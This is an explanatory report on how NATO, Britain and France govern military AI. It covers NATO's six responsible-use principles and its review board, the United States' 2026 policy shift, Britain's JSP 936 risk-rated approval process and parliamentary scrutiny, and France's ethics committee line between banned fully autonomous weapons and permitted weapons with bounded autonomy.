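# How NATO, Britain and France govern military AI, and where they stand on a treaty

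## What have NATO's members agreed on military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as reading satellite images, predicting when a vehicle will break down, planning operations, finding targets and sometimes attacking them. In October 2021 NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, endorsed six principles for using it responsibly. Britain's Ministry of Defence and France's defence ethics committee have also issued texts. All three rely mostly on principles, testing and holding officials responsible for the results. Governments have also been debating at the United Nations whether weapons that pick their own targets need international rules.

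NATO's members have agreed on assurance for military AI, rather than an arms limit. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system and using it to argue how much confidence the system deserves. A defence ministry that relies on assurance checks its own systems against its own standards and may field whatever passes. An arms limit is an international rule, binding or political, that bans or restricts a weapon or its use. A party to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, for example, may not keep the mines, however carefully it has tested them.

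NATO's members start from existing law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to check whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully, which is called a legal weapons review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

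An autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments dispute the wording, and international forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Conventional Weapons Convention). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a rule.

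### The six principles

NATO's published summary of its 2021 AI strategy begins with the Principles of Responsible Use. They cover all types of AI, from software that forecasts demand for spare parts to software that guides a missile. Members committed to the principles at every stage of a system's life, both for applications they develop and for those they consider deploying.

The first principle is lawfulness. Members will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable". This creates no new duty, since armed forces already had to obey the law. The, "as applicable" qualifier matters because allies have not all ratified the same treaties and disagree about how far human rights law applies on battlefields abroad. The same use of the same system can therefore be lawful for one ally and unlawful for another.

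Under NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability, members must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human being must clearly bear responsibility. NATO did not settle whether that person is the developer, the commander who fields the system or the operator, or when that person must exercise judgement. The quoted phrase resembles US policy on autonomous weapons, which uses "judgment" fairly loosely. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, which can then operate on its own without anyone approving each strike. An ally that wants a person to approve each strike can also read NATO's words as requiring that.

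NATO's principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national bodies need ways to verify and validate them. Who has to be able to understand an application is an open question. An engineer investigating an accident wants logs and version histories, while an operator with thirty seconds to spare wants to know why the software marked one truck and not another.

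Of the six principles, reliability is the easiest to test. Each application needs "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service. The principle sets no maximum error rate, so if a recognition tool is wrong once in fifty times, the ally that owns it decides whether that is good enough.

A governable system keeps to its intended function, allows suitable interaction with people, and lets its users detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. Whoever writes the specification decides how quickly the off-switch must work and whether it must still work when an enemy is jamming the radio link.

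Members promise to take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets, but they don't commit to a particular result. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO mentions gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. Members have not set a level of bias that would by itself keep a system out of service.

None of this is a treaty. NATO describes the principles as a baseline and says they "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments". Members that have their own principles keep them; Britain's defence ministry, for example, has five. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), the alliance's six principles strongly reflect the five that the US Department of Defense had already adopted in 2020. An academic article, *Toward a Balanced Approach*, lists those five as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and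 governable. NATO added lawfulness and replaced "equitable" with bias mitigation.

### The 2024 revision

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 but left the six principles unchanged. It now called it vital to use generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound, "as soon as possible" where applicable. It also planned an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence innovation. In 2021 NATO had written only that national test centres "could" support its plans. Other new goals included assessment templates, greater interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, and measurable steps to bring AI into national forces through NATO's defence planning.

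Three years after its members promised to test their AI, NATO wrote that it needed a better understanding of which testing services, skilled testers and accreditation bodies existed and how mature they were.

The reliability principle is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. NATO itself distinguishes narrow AI, which performs a specific task, from foundation models, which perform many. A staff officer may use the same chatbot to draft a supply request and to compare plans of attack. Test results for the first task are poor evidence about the second, and the "well-defined use case" that members promised in 2021 becomes difficult to specify. The published text contains no solution. The full strategy may have one, but NATO has released only summaries of both versions, and Breaking Defense found few details in the second.

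### The Review Board and its missing standard

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (the Review Board) to put the principles into practice, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

The founding document that NATO published describes fairly light oversight. Within NATO's organisation, the people who lead or own AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. The board produces toolkits to help them, which members may also use. The board's key product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO specified a "process standard", which certifies how a team designed, documented and tested a system, not that the system reaches a given level of accuracy.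 NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard once the board issued it, but adoption is voluntary for national armed forces.

A project owner who fills in a self-assessment usually wants the project to go ahead. The functions NATO gave the board include no inspection of members' systems, no power to halt a project and no duty to publish results. NATO also told the board not to let its products put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of bringing AI into service quickly. There is a case for that instruction, because members can ignore the board's products and surely would ignore a slow and burdensome standard. But a hurried project team can also use it to object to any check that takes time, and the founding document does not explain how to decide when a barrier is necessary.

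The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, as NATO (2023) announced. The standard was meant to turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. There is no public sign that the board finished, and no text had been made public by November 2026. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a slide presentation from the alliance's headquarters in May 2024 (Nguyen, 2024), lists NATO's policies and milestones in the field year by year but includes no certification standard. Two months later, the revised strategy still listed "a growing range of standards" among its desired outcomes. NATO may have issued the standard internally, or put the work into its assessment templates instead. Either way, companies and parliaments have no published standard against which to judge a project.

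### Would shared principles help a commander?

The practical argument for common principles is interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to operate together. *NATO Leadership on Ethical AI Is Key to Future Interoperability*, an early statement of this argument from the Washington think tank CEPA, warned that without a NATO-led effort to align ethical principles, nations might field AI systems that hinder joint operations. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that agreement on policy helps allies fit together their doctrine, procedures, legal frameworks and technical measures, while ethical gaps between them could endanger a coalition's political cohesion and success. NATO gave the same reason in 2021, when it described the principles as a source of coherence that would "enable interoperability".

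In a hypothetical case, a Dutch artillery commander is serving in a NATO force in Estonia. An American AI tool has compared drone video with radar data and proposes as a target a vehicle under trees, which it classifies as an air-defence launcher with 91 per cent confidence. The Dutch guns are the only ones in range, and the vehicle will probably move within minutes.

The Netherlands and the United States have both endorsed the six principles, so the commander can reasonably suppose that someone in the United States defined a use for the tool and tested it for that use, that a named person is accountable for it, and that someone can switch it off. The principles also give Dutch and American liaison officers a common vocabulary for arranging these matters before the operation starts.

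At that moment the commander needs more specific information, including whether the testers tried the tool on snow-covered forest or mostly on open desert, and how often it mistook a timber lorry for a launcher. The commander also needs to know whether 91 per cent means that about nine in ten such detections proved correct and, if so, on what data. The commander can decline the proposal but probably cannot switch off software that runs on American servers, so the tool is governable for its owner but hardly at all for its user. The legal position also differs, because the Netherlands is a party to Additional Protocol I and its commander must do everything feasible to verify that the vehicle is a military objective. An American lawyer's approval of the tool does not discharge that duty.

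Researchers call the question of whether a force's own principles allow it to use an ally's AI "ethical interoperability", as distinct from whether their equipment connects. The problem can arise within a single country. In the US Army's 2020 exercise Project Convergence, satellites run by intelligence agencies reportedly passed AI-processed target data to artillery units in under twenty seconds. The Department of Defense had a principle of governability, which required that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the intelligence agencies' own list had no such principle.

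The owner could disclose how the system behaves, but it wants to keep secret most of the information the user would need to verify the system. Benchmark scores are the least sensitive thing to share, but they show little about whether a system is governable, because that depends on the organisation around it as well as on the code. Adding a description of the organisation's procedures and chain of command would help more. Even then, the Dutch would not know how the Americans had tested the tool over its lifetime, and the reliability principle depends on that testing. A complete history of design, data and testing would answer nearly every question, but no defence ministry is likely to share one, even with an ally.

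To get round this, ethicists have proposed that allies agree in advance on a set of systems, uses and settings that are very unlikely to breach any participant's principles. The ally that owns a tool would then certify that it falls within the set. Weather forecasting and maintenance planning would qualify easily. Some dangerous systems might also qualify if they are well understood, such as the US Navy's Aegis system, which helps crews to defend ships against missiles and which several allies already operate. The owner would have collected most of the evidence for its own approval process, and an ally caught issuing false certificates would damage a relationship it values.

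The Dutch case is a harder test of the proposal. Negotiators would have to define the permitted use narrowly, perhaps as one tool, used against specific types of vehicle, in terrain where its owner has tested it, with a second sensor to confirm each target. That seems feasible for a planned operation, but much less so for a coalition that forms in a week. The certificate is also only as reliable as the approval process behind it, and for most European allies the most important process is the American one.

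### What Washington now requires

In late 2024 the Pentagon was still building on its 2020 principles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* described a growing library of interactive guides, with some planned for allies. The second Trump administration changed direction. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. A passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefines "Responsible AI". The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" and use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to bring all existing AI guidance into line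 with the memorandum.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. The strategy's list of "blockers" that officials should eliminate includes "test and evaluation and certification", which NATO's reliability principle depends on. The list does not name responsible AI, so Defense One (2026) went slightly beyond the text when it reported that the strategy counts responsible AI as a blocker.

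The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, strikes a different balance. Two of its four pillars are assurance and accountability, and the other two are adoption and adaptation. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The two American documents of 2026 compare with NATO's six principles as follows.

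| NATO principle | Nearest provision in the US documents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI must operate in accordance with applicable law; contracts must allow "any lawful use" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, in a passage mainly about civil liberties |
| Explainability and traceability | Verification and validation, but no requirement that users can understand a system |
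| Reliability | AI must be "reliable, robust"; agencies must test it, though the January strategy treats testing rules as possible blockers |
| Governability | "Controllability": the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action |
| Bias mitigation | A ban on embedding "ideological bias" and benchmarks for "objectivity"; nothing on ethnicity or gender in data |

The United States has not publicly rescinded its 2020 list of principles, and in March 2026 a Department of the Air Force web page still carried the plan for implementing it. But neither of the 2026 documents mentions the list, and the January order to realign existing guidance gives officials grounds to set it aside. The new documents seem to keep reliability, human control and accountability in different words, largely drop explainability, and use "bias" to mean something else. How much testing takes place under the new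 rules is not public.

The rules on weapons are also being revised. Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in US weapons since 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023. Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions but keeping their structure. No new version of the directive had appeared publicly by November. Congress may know more than the public, because the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

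As officials usually read it, the directive would not cover the American tool in the Dutch case. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and here a human commander decides whether to fire. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the definition should include software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its wording would still exclude a tool that only makes proposals, although CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

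Two bills in Congress would address the gap directly. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported in June. A Senate bill would require human oversight of autonomous weapons, with a manual override until they are about as reliable as crewed systems, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). The measures already in law mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress.

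ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, says European governments had planned on the assumption that US policy would stay within the common principles and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. It concludes that the Americans have "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy", and it urges Europeans to become able to use military AI without the United States. The June memorandum is closer to NATO's wording on assurance and control than this conclusion suggests, but the texts support ICDS on speed and on what "responsible" means.

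Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which affects European defence ministries that have already bought American systems. Each replacement can change how a targeting tool behaves, so a ministry's tests of an earlier version may not apply to the one it now runs. Trump's memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system on which US forces depend without Washington's knowledge and approval. It does not extend this protection to allies using the same system, so a European buyer would have to negotiate its own contract terms for notice of changes and the right to retest.

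## How does Britain check its own military AI?

NATO leaves most of the checking to its members. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence writes the rules for military AI, and the services and agencies that want a system mostly apply the rules themselves. Only the riskiest cases must go to senior officials or ministers.

According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the ministry's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 set it four objectives: to become "AI ready", adopt AI "at pace and scale", strengthen Britain's defence AI industry, and shape global developments in favour of security, stability and democratic values. The first three are largely about getting more AI into service. The ministry dealt with ethics in a companion paper.

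### The five principles

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers AI in everything from office software to weapons. Its first principle, human-centricity, requires staff to assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the people British forces attack. Under the principle of responsibility, a person must answer for each part of a system, and an officer should not accept that role without control that matches the risks. This is more specific than NATO's wording.

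The principle of understanding requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs well enough to do their jobs. Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for unintended harm and reduce it, at the start and as the system changes. Reliability requires a system to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The list largely overlaps with NATO's six principles, except that the ministry treats obeying the law as a separate duty that comes first.

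The ministry spent over 18 months drafting the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts. They tested drafts on hypothetical military uses. The ministry also convened an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of academics, company engineers, officials and a campaigner, which had met three times by publication. The panel is only advisory, and it had no part in writing the policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety.

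The ministry wanted its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It wanted teams to explore ambitious ideas and solve ethical problems through design, testing and operating procedures, rather than drop ideas at the outset. It therefore has no list of forbidden systems, whereas France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ministry accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver responsibly, but expects to find that out during development.

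### Control without a person watching

The main restriction on weapons is that any that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can supervise the weapon live, or control it beforehand by setting limits on how it operates. The Ministry of Defence thinks requiring live supervision could needlessly hold back a weapon that has to act faster than people can.

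Ministers explained the idea further in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024). They count any decision by a qualified person that limits or directs the system as human involvement, so designers, testers and trainers contribute as well as operators. How much a weapon may do alone depends on its surroundings. A fast air-defence system or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city.

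There are good reasons to control a weapon by setting limits in advance. An engineer who limited it properly six months earlier may exercise more real control than a tired operator who has two seconds to press "approve". But this control depends on how strict the limits are. A commander has a fair idea of what a weapon may hit if it is released over five square kilometres of empty sea for ten minutes, but not if it is released over a province for a week. The ministry has not published a threshold beyond which the settings are too loose to count as control.

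### From risk rating to approval

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions. It applies to target recognition, planning tools and chatbots for personnel departments, but not to search engines or low-risk office software. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in November 2024. Teams that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the added risk.

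A project team starts by taking legal advice and identifying its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees the arrangements for responsible use. It then assesses the ethical risk, and repeats this whenever the project changes materially. The team grades the risk by how severe and how likely the harm would be, and the grade determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
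|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision |

The grade reflects residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This is reasonable in principle, since the system should never enter service without its safeguards. But a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards will understate the risk and so send the project to a more junior approver, who may be less likely to notice the error.

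The ministry has some protections against this. It gives special attention to AI that applies force and to novel or contentious uses, and its directive requires the central AI policy unit to see such cases when the ethical risk is high enough. The directive also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent check for large or ethically risky projects.

Teams have to produce a good deal of evidence. They define the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, known as its operational design domain, and set performance targets for those conditions. They analyse hazards and record where their data came from. They keep separate data for training the model, for testing it during development and for a final check by a different team. They have to show that the system works throughout its intended conditions, including at the edges, and behaves safely outside them.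 They must also record each model's assumptions and known errors.

The Ministry of Defence does not require anyone to explain every individual output, because it accepts that this may be impossible with machine learning. It relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. There is no common pass mark, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The lack of a common standard seems unavoidable in rules that cover both missiles and payroll, but it means that an outsider cannot tell from the directive how accurate a British targeting tool has to be.

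After approval, staff must monitor performance in service, retest after updates and take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably. The ministry can therefore stop a project, which NATO's Review Board cannot do. Each part of the ministry must also send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check.

The 2022 paper confirms that every new British weapon also goes through a separate legal review. JSP 936 does not mention Article 36 by name, but it requires legal advice at the start and at later stages. It also requires teams to analyse how they have divided tasks between people and machines, partly to provide evidence for "legal reviews". Lawyers cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish a warship from a ferry unless engineers tell them how often it confuses the two.

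The directive also covers foreign AI. A senior officer must be satisfied that an ally's tool meets British policy before British forces use it, and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. If an American supplier keeps replacing the model inside a tool, an officer might have to decide repeatedly whether the tool still meets that policy.

### A ship under missile attack

In its 2022 paper, the Ministry of Defence gives one example to justify control without live supervision. A ship facing hypersonic weapons may need defences that can detect a threat "and open fire faster than a human could react". The example is one sentence long, and the details that follow are invented to show how the rules would apply.

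A hypersonic missile travels at five times the speed of sound or more, which is about 1.7 kilometres a second at sea level. If the ship's radar first detects it 35 kilometres away, the crew has about 20 seconds. The computer must identify the object, choose an interceptor and launch it early enough to reach the missile at a safe distance. An officer could perhaps approve one launch in that time, but hardly six against missiles from different directions.

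The project team takes legal advice and defines the intended conditions as open ocean, during hostilities, with no friendly missiles in the air nearby. It designs an automatic mode that fires only at objects heading for the ship at more than one kilometre a second, which is faster than any airliner or fighter flies.

The team then rates the ethical risk, and its judgement about one safeguard can change who approves the weapon. Shooting down an airliner would be a catastrophe, but the team considers it very unlikely with the speed rule in place, so it might rate the residual risk as major and send the project to a ministry-wide committee. If an engineer then points out that jamming could corrupt the speed measurement, and the team takes that seriously, the rating may rise to severe, which would send the decision to the Second Permanent Secretary.

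Humans are involved mainly in choosing the settings. The captain decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off and which directions it covers, but nobody approves individual shots. The team has to write down who is accountable for each of these decisions. The captain also needs to know about the jamming problem, because deciding sensibly when to rely on the speed rule requires knowing when it fails.

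Testing is difficult because few recordings of hypersonic attacks on ships exist. The team will have to use simulated data and check that the software responds to it as it would to real data. It must also decide what the system should do if a radar fails during an attack. The system could "fail safe" and hold its fire, in which case the ship may be lost, or "fail operational" and continue with poorer information, in which case it may shoot down an aircraft that is not part of the attack. The directive requires careful thought about this choice but does not specify which option to use.

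Meanwhile, the lawyers carry out the Article 36 review. A defence against missiles over open ocean is probably one of the easier autonomous weapons to justify, because few civilians are present and the target is itself a weapon. The lawyers might still attach conditions, which the engineers could build into the system's settings.

A year later the navy sends the ship to a narrow strait full of tankers, beneath a busy air route. The software is the same, but the context has changed, so the ministry's rules require a fresh look at how people control the system and who is responsible. A major software update would require new tests and possibly another legal review. The example is in some ways an easy one, because the target's speed separates it from nearly everything else in the sky. A system that had to tell soldiers from farmers could not rely on any single measurement.

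### What the senior officers reported

By 2025, 17 organisations had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. They included the army, the navy, the air force, the defence police and the nuclear weapons establishment. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises their first round of annual statements.

It concludes that the ministry's implementation of responsible AI is "at a formative stage". In every statement, the biggest problem was the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some organisations were not using AI yet. Others reported inconsistent contract terms, suppliers of uneven quality and difficulty turning general policy into advice for a particular system.

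The senior officers "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". They ensure that suitable procedures exist and leave the testing to project teams and technical experts. This is normal for a senior post, and an officer responsible for dozens of projects could not test them all. But relying on specialists makes the shortage of them more serious, because an annual statement is reliable only if the technical work behind it is sound.

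The Ministry of Defence also reports that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity". That judgement is based on statements from the organisations being assessed. The report covers organisational maturity and explicitly excludes the wider impacts of AI. It does not give the number of systems at each risk grade, how many projects an approver rejected or halted, how often a tool made mistakes in operations, or whether anyone was harmed. The ministry could publish at least the first two figures without revealing much to an enemy. The report ends with a promise to act on its recommendations, but the published text does not list them. There was no sign of a 2026 edition by November.

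### The Lords ask for proof

A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons before the directive existed and reported in December 2023. It agreed with the government's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible, but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. Ministers replied two months later.

The Lords wanted official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons. Ministers refused, mainly because they feared that campaigners would use a definition as the starting point for a ban. The two sides disagreed less about human control. The Lords asked the government to build it into every stage of a system's life, above all the selection and attack of targets. Ministers answered that they already did so through policy and testing before use, targeting procedures during use and investigations afterwards, but they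 set no minimum level of human control.

On legal weapons reviews, the committee asked the government to show Parliament that its system worked for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a new review. The Ministry of Defence replied that reviews are iterative and that "material changes" to a weapon would make a new one appropriate. It admitted that the process would have to adapt to learning systems. The Lords had asked for evidence that the process works, but the ministry only described it. A weapon that adjusts itself slightly every day might never undergo a single change large enough to count as material, and so might never prompt a new review.

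Ministers agreed that operators need proper training, though not as much knowledge as a software engineer. They would not commit to publishing annual spending on AI, saying that its cost is usually hard to separate from that of larger programmes. They compared working it out to pricing the AI inside a smartphone.

The committee had also found that the ethics panel was not transparent enough. It asked for the panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, and for a wider remit that included autonomous weapons. Ministers accepted that they had "more to do" and promised to publish most of this material, but said that the remit was already wide enough. The ministry has since published minutes, which show how rarely the panel meets. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the eleventh meeting took place on 3 December 2025, ten months after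 the tenth. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised a schedule. After a reorganisation, the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel.

At that meeting officials asked for views on updating the policy on responsible AI, which dates from before ChatGPT. Panel members wanted more attention to AI agents, cyber security and ways for a person to disagree with a machine. Some also wanted a stronger emphasis on the ethical risks of not using AI, so the panel does more than urge restraint. Its advice is specific enough to be useful, but one ninety-minute meeting in ten months is not much scrutiny for a department of this size.

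The campaign group Drone Wars called the Lords' report "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), since the committee's members came from the political and security establishment. Peter Burt of Drone Wars complained that the government's reply merely restated existing plans, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. His criticism is fair for much of the reply. About nine months later, though, ministers delivered the directive they had promised, and it is far more concrete than anything available to the Lords.

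### The Commons ask for speed

The House of Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report left the ethics of lethal force to the Lords committee and made nearly the opposite complaint to theirs. It found a "say-do gap" between speeches about AI and actual use, because few applications had got beyond small experiments. It wanted the ministry to be more comfortable with risk and rapid development. The ministry can meet both committees' demands only if it can test quickly, and it lacks the specialists to do that.

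The committee criticised the 2022 strategy for having few targets or measures of success. Under the strategy, every part of defence had to respond within six months, yet two and a half years later only the army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The ministry also missed one of its few dated targets, to provide cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister in the previous government, had conceded to the inquiry that the ministry was not fully prepared and said "I would like to go a lot further".

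The committee also thought responsibility was spread too widely. The head of the Defence AI Centre, which leads on technical matters, held only one-star rank, and some witnesses were unsure whether the centre had a physical location. The committee wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI. The ministry said in the 2022 strategy that AI had no single owner because every part of defence had a role.

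The committee found very little information about what skills the ministry thought it needed. A senior official told the inquiry that a new pay framework offered the median private-sector rate and could add up to £18,000 a year for some staff. This was a substantial response to evidence the Lords had heard that the ministry paid AI specialists about half as much as businesses did. But the problem remained in October 2025, when the senior officers again put skills first among their concerns.

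The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's formal reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), on 4 April 2025. The ministry's leaders have since taken up the call for speed. In a letter to personnel dated 10 June 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and senior colleagues stressed the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

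CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but have not necessarily addressed AI's particular demands, including the specialist judgement needed to tell whether a product works. It recommends that Britain develop a market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers. Outside assessors could ease the shortage of skilled staff and would have less stake in a project than the team running it, but the ministry would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor assessment.

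## Which weapons does France rule out?

France has ruled out one category of weapon in advance, which Britain has declined to do. France refuses lethal weapons that can act outside the limits humans set, which it calls SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*). It accepts, on conditions, lethal weapons that find and attack targets within those limits, which it calls SALIA (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*). A committee of advisers drew the line between the two, which determines how much France has given up.

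### The committee and its definitions

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, launched the defence ethics committee in January 2020 in a speech, *Lancement du comité d’éthique de la Défense* (2020). The minister appoints its 18 military and civilian members. The first chairman came from France's highest administrative court, and the first members included two retired generals, a serving rear-admiral, a neurologist, a historian, a bank president and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre. Some held posts in the ministry, including the head of its strategy directorate. The minister does not have to follow the committee's advice.

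Parly immediately asked the French Defence Ethics Committee about autonomous weapons. The government had already renounced SALA, and Parly had promised in 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The committee's main task was therefore to define and justify an existing policy. It answered in April 2021 with its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*. The English version uses LAWS for SALA and PALWS for SALIA.

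The committee defines a SALA as a lethal weapon system programmed to be "capable of changing its own rules ...", particularly those for engaging targets, "beyond a determined framework of use". To meet the definition, the system must also be able to compute decisions and act on them "without any assessment of the situation by human military command".

A SALIA is a lethal weapon system that integrates automation and software. After assessing the situation, commanders can assign it, under their own responsibility, "the computation and execution of tasks related to critical functions". These include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, "within time and space limits and under conditions". A SALIA must have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.

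Because engagement is on that list, a SALIA may fire without anyone approving the shot. Many SALIA are therefore autonomous weapons in the usual sense. The committee notes that some systems the Red Cross calls autonomous count as semi-autonomous under French joint doctrine.

| Type of system | Example | The committee's position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A Reaper drone with a crew on the ground | Outside the opinion |
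| Decision support | Software that classifies objects for an officer | Outside the opinion |
| Automated | A naval mine that reacts to a passing warship | Too simple to count as a SALIA |
| SALIA | A drone that searches a set area for set targets | Acceptable on conditions |
| SALA | A drone that can extend its own mission | France should not use, make or export it |

Taken literally, the definitions leave a gap, because a weapon that cannot change its own rules but has poor safeguards is neither a SALA nor a SALIA. The committee insists that the distinction between SALA and SALIA cannot depend only on people using a weapon properly, so it presumably would not want France to field such a weapon.

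### Four reasons to refuse SALA

The committee argues that a SALA would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the president and government must be free to direct the armed forces. It also argues that nobody could be sure a SALA would comply with humanitarian law, and that it would violate military ethics, which the committee describes as honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity.

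The arguments about command and the constitution follow almost directly from the definition, because commanders can't reliably control a weapon that can rewrite its orders. Both are strong reasons for France to rule out such weapons, but the constitutional one gives other countries no reason to agree.

The legal argument is less specific to SALA. The committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve such cases the same way, so an answer is hard to program. A SALIA would raise the same difficulty if it met such a person inside its permitted area.

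The committee's main ethical concern is the dignity of French soldiers, and it warns that SALA could cause an identity crisis in the forces. Campaigners often start from human dignity more generally. According to Pelliard's *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, holds that human dignity requires people to keep control of the decision to kill. If that argument succeeds, it also counts against any SALIA that fires at people without a human approving the shot.

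### What France wants from SALIA

The committee expects SALIA to help French forces in five ways:

- **Performance:** they can react to hypersonic missiles and swarms of drones faster than people can.
- **Pertinence:** they can process more data than soldiers can absorb, and help to penetrate strong defences.
- **Precision:** they can take more factors into account when identifying a target and estimating harm to civilians.
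- **Protection:** they can clear explosives or enter contaminated areas in place of soldiers.
- **Permanence:** they can stay at sea or in the air for longer than a crew.

The committee cites no trials to support these expectations. It also warns that operators may trust the machine blindly or lose track of what it is doing, that an enemy may hack it, and that political leaders may use force too readily when no French soldier is in danger.

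The committee is particularly worried about responsibility after an accident. Its example is Phalanx, an American naval gun system that can detect, classify and engage targets without human intervention once a crew has switched it on. If Phalanx shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators would have to establish who chose to use it in that environment, whether they knew such an error was possible, and whether the designers had documented that possibility.

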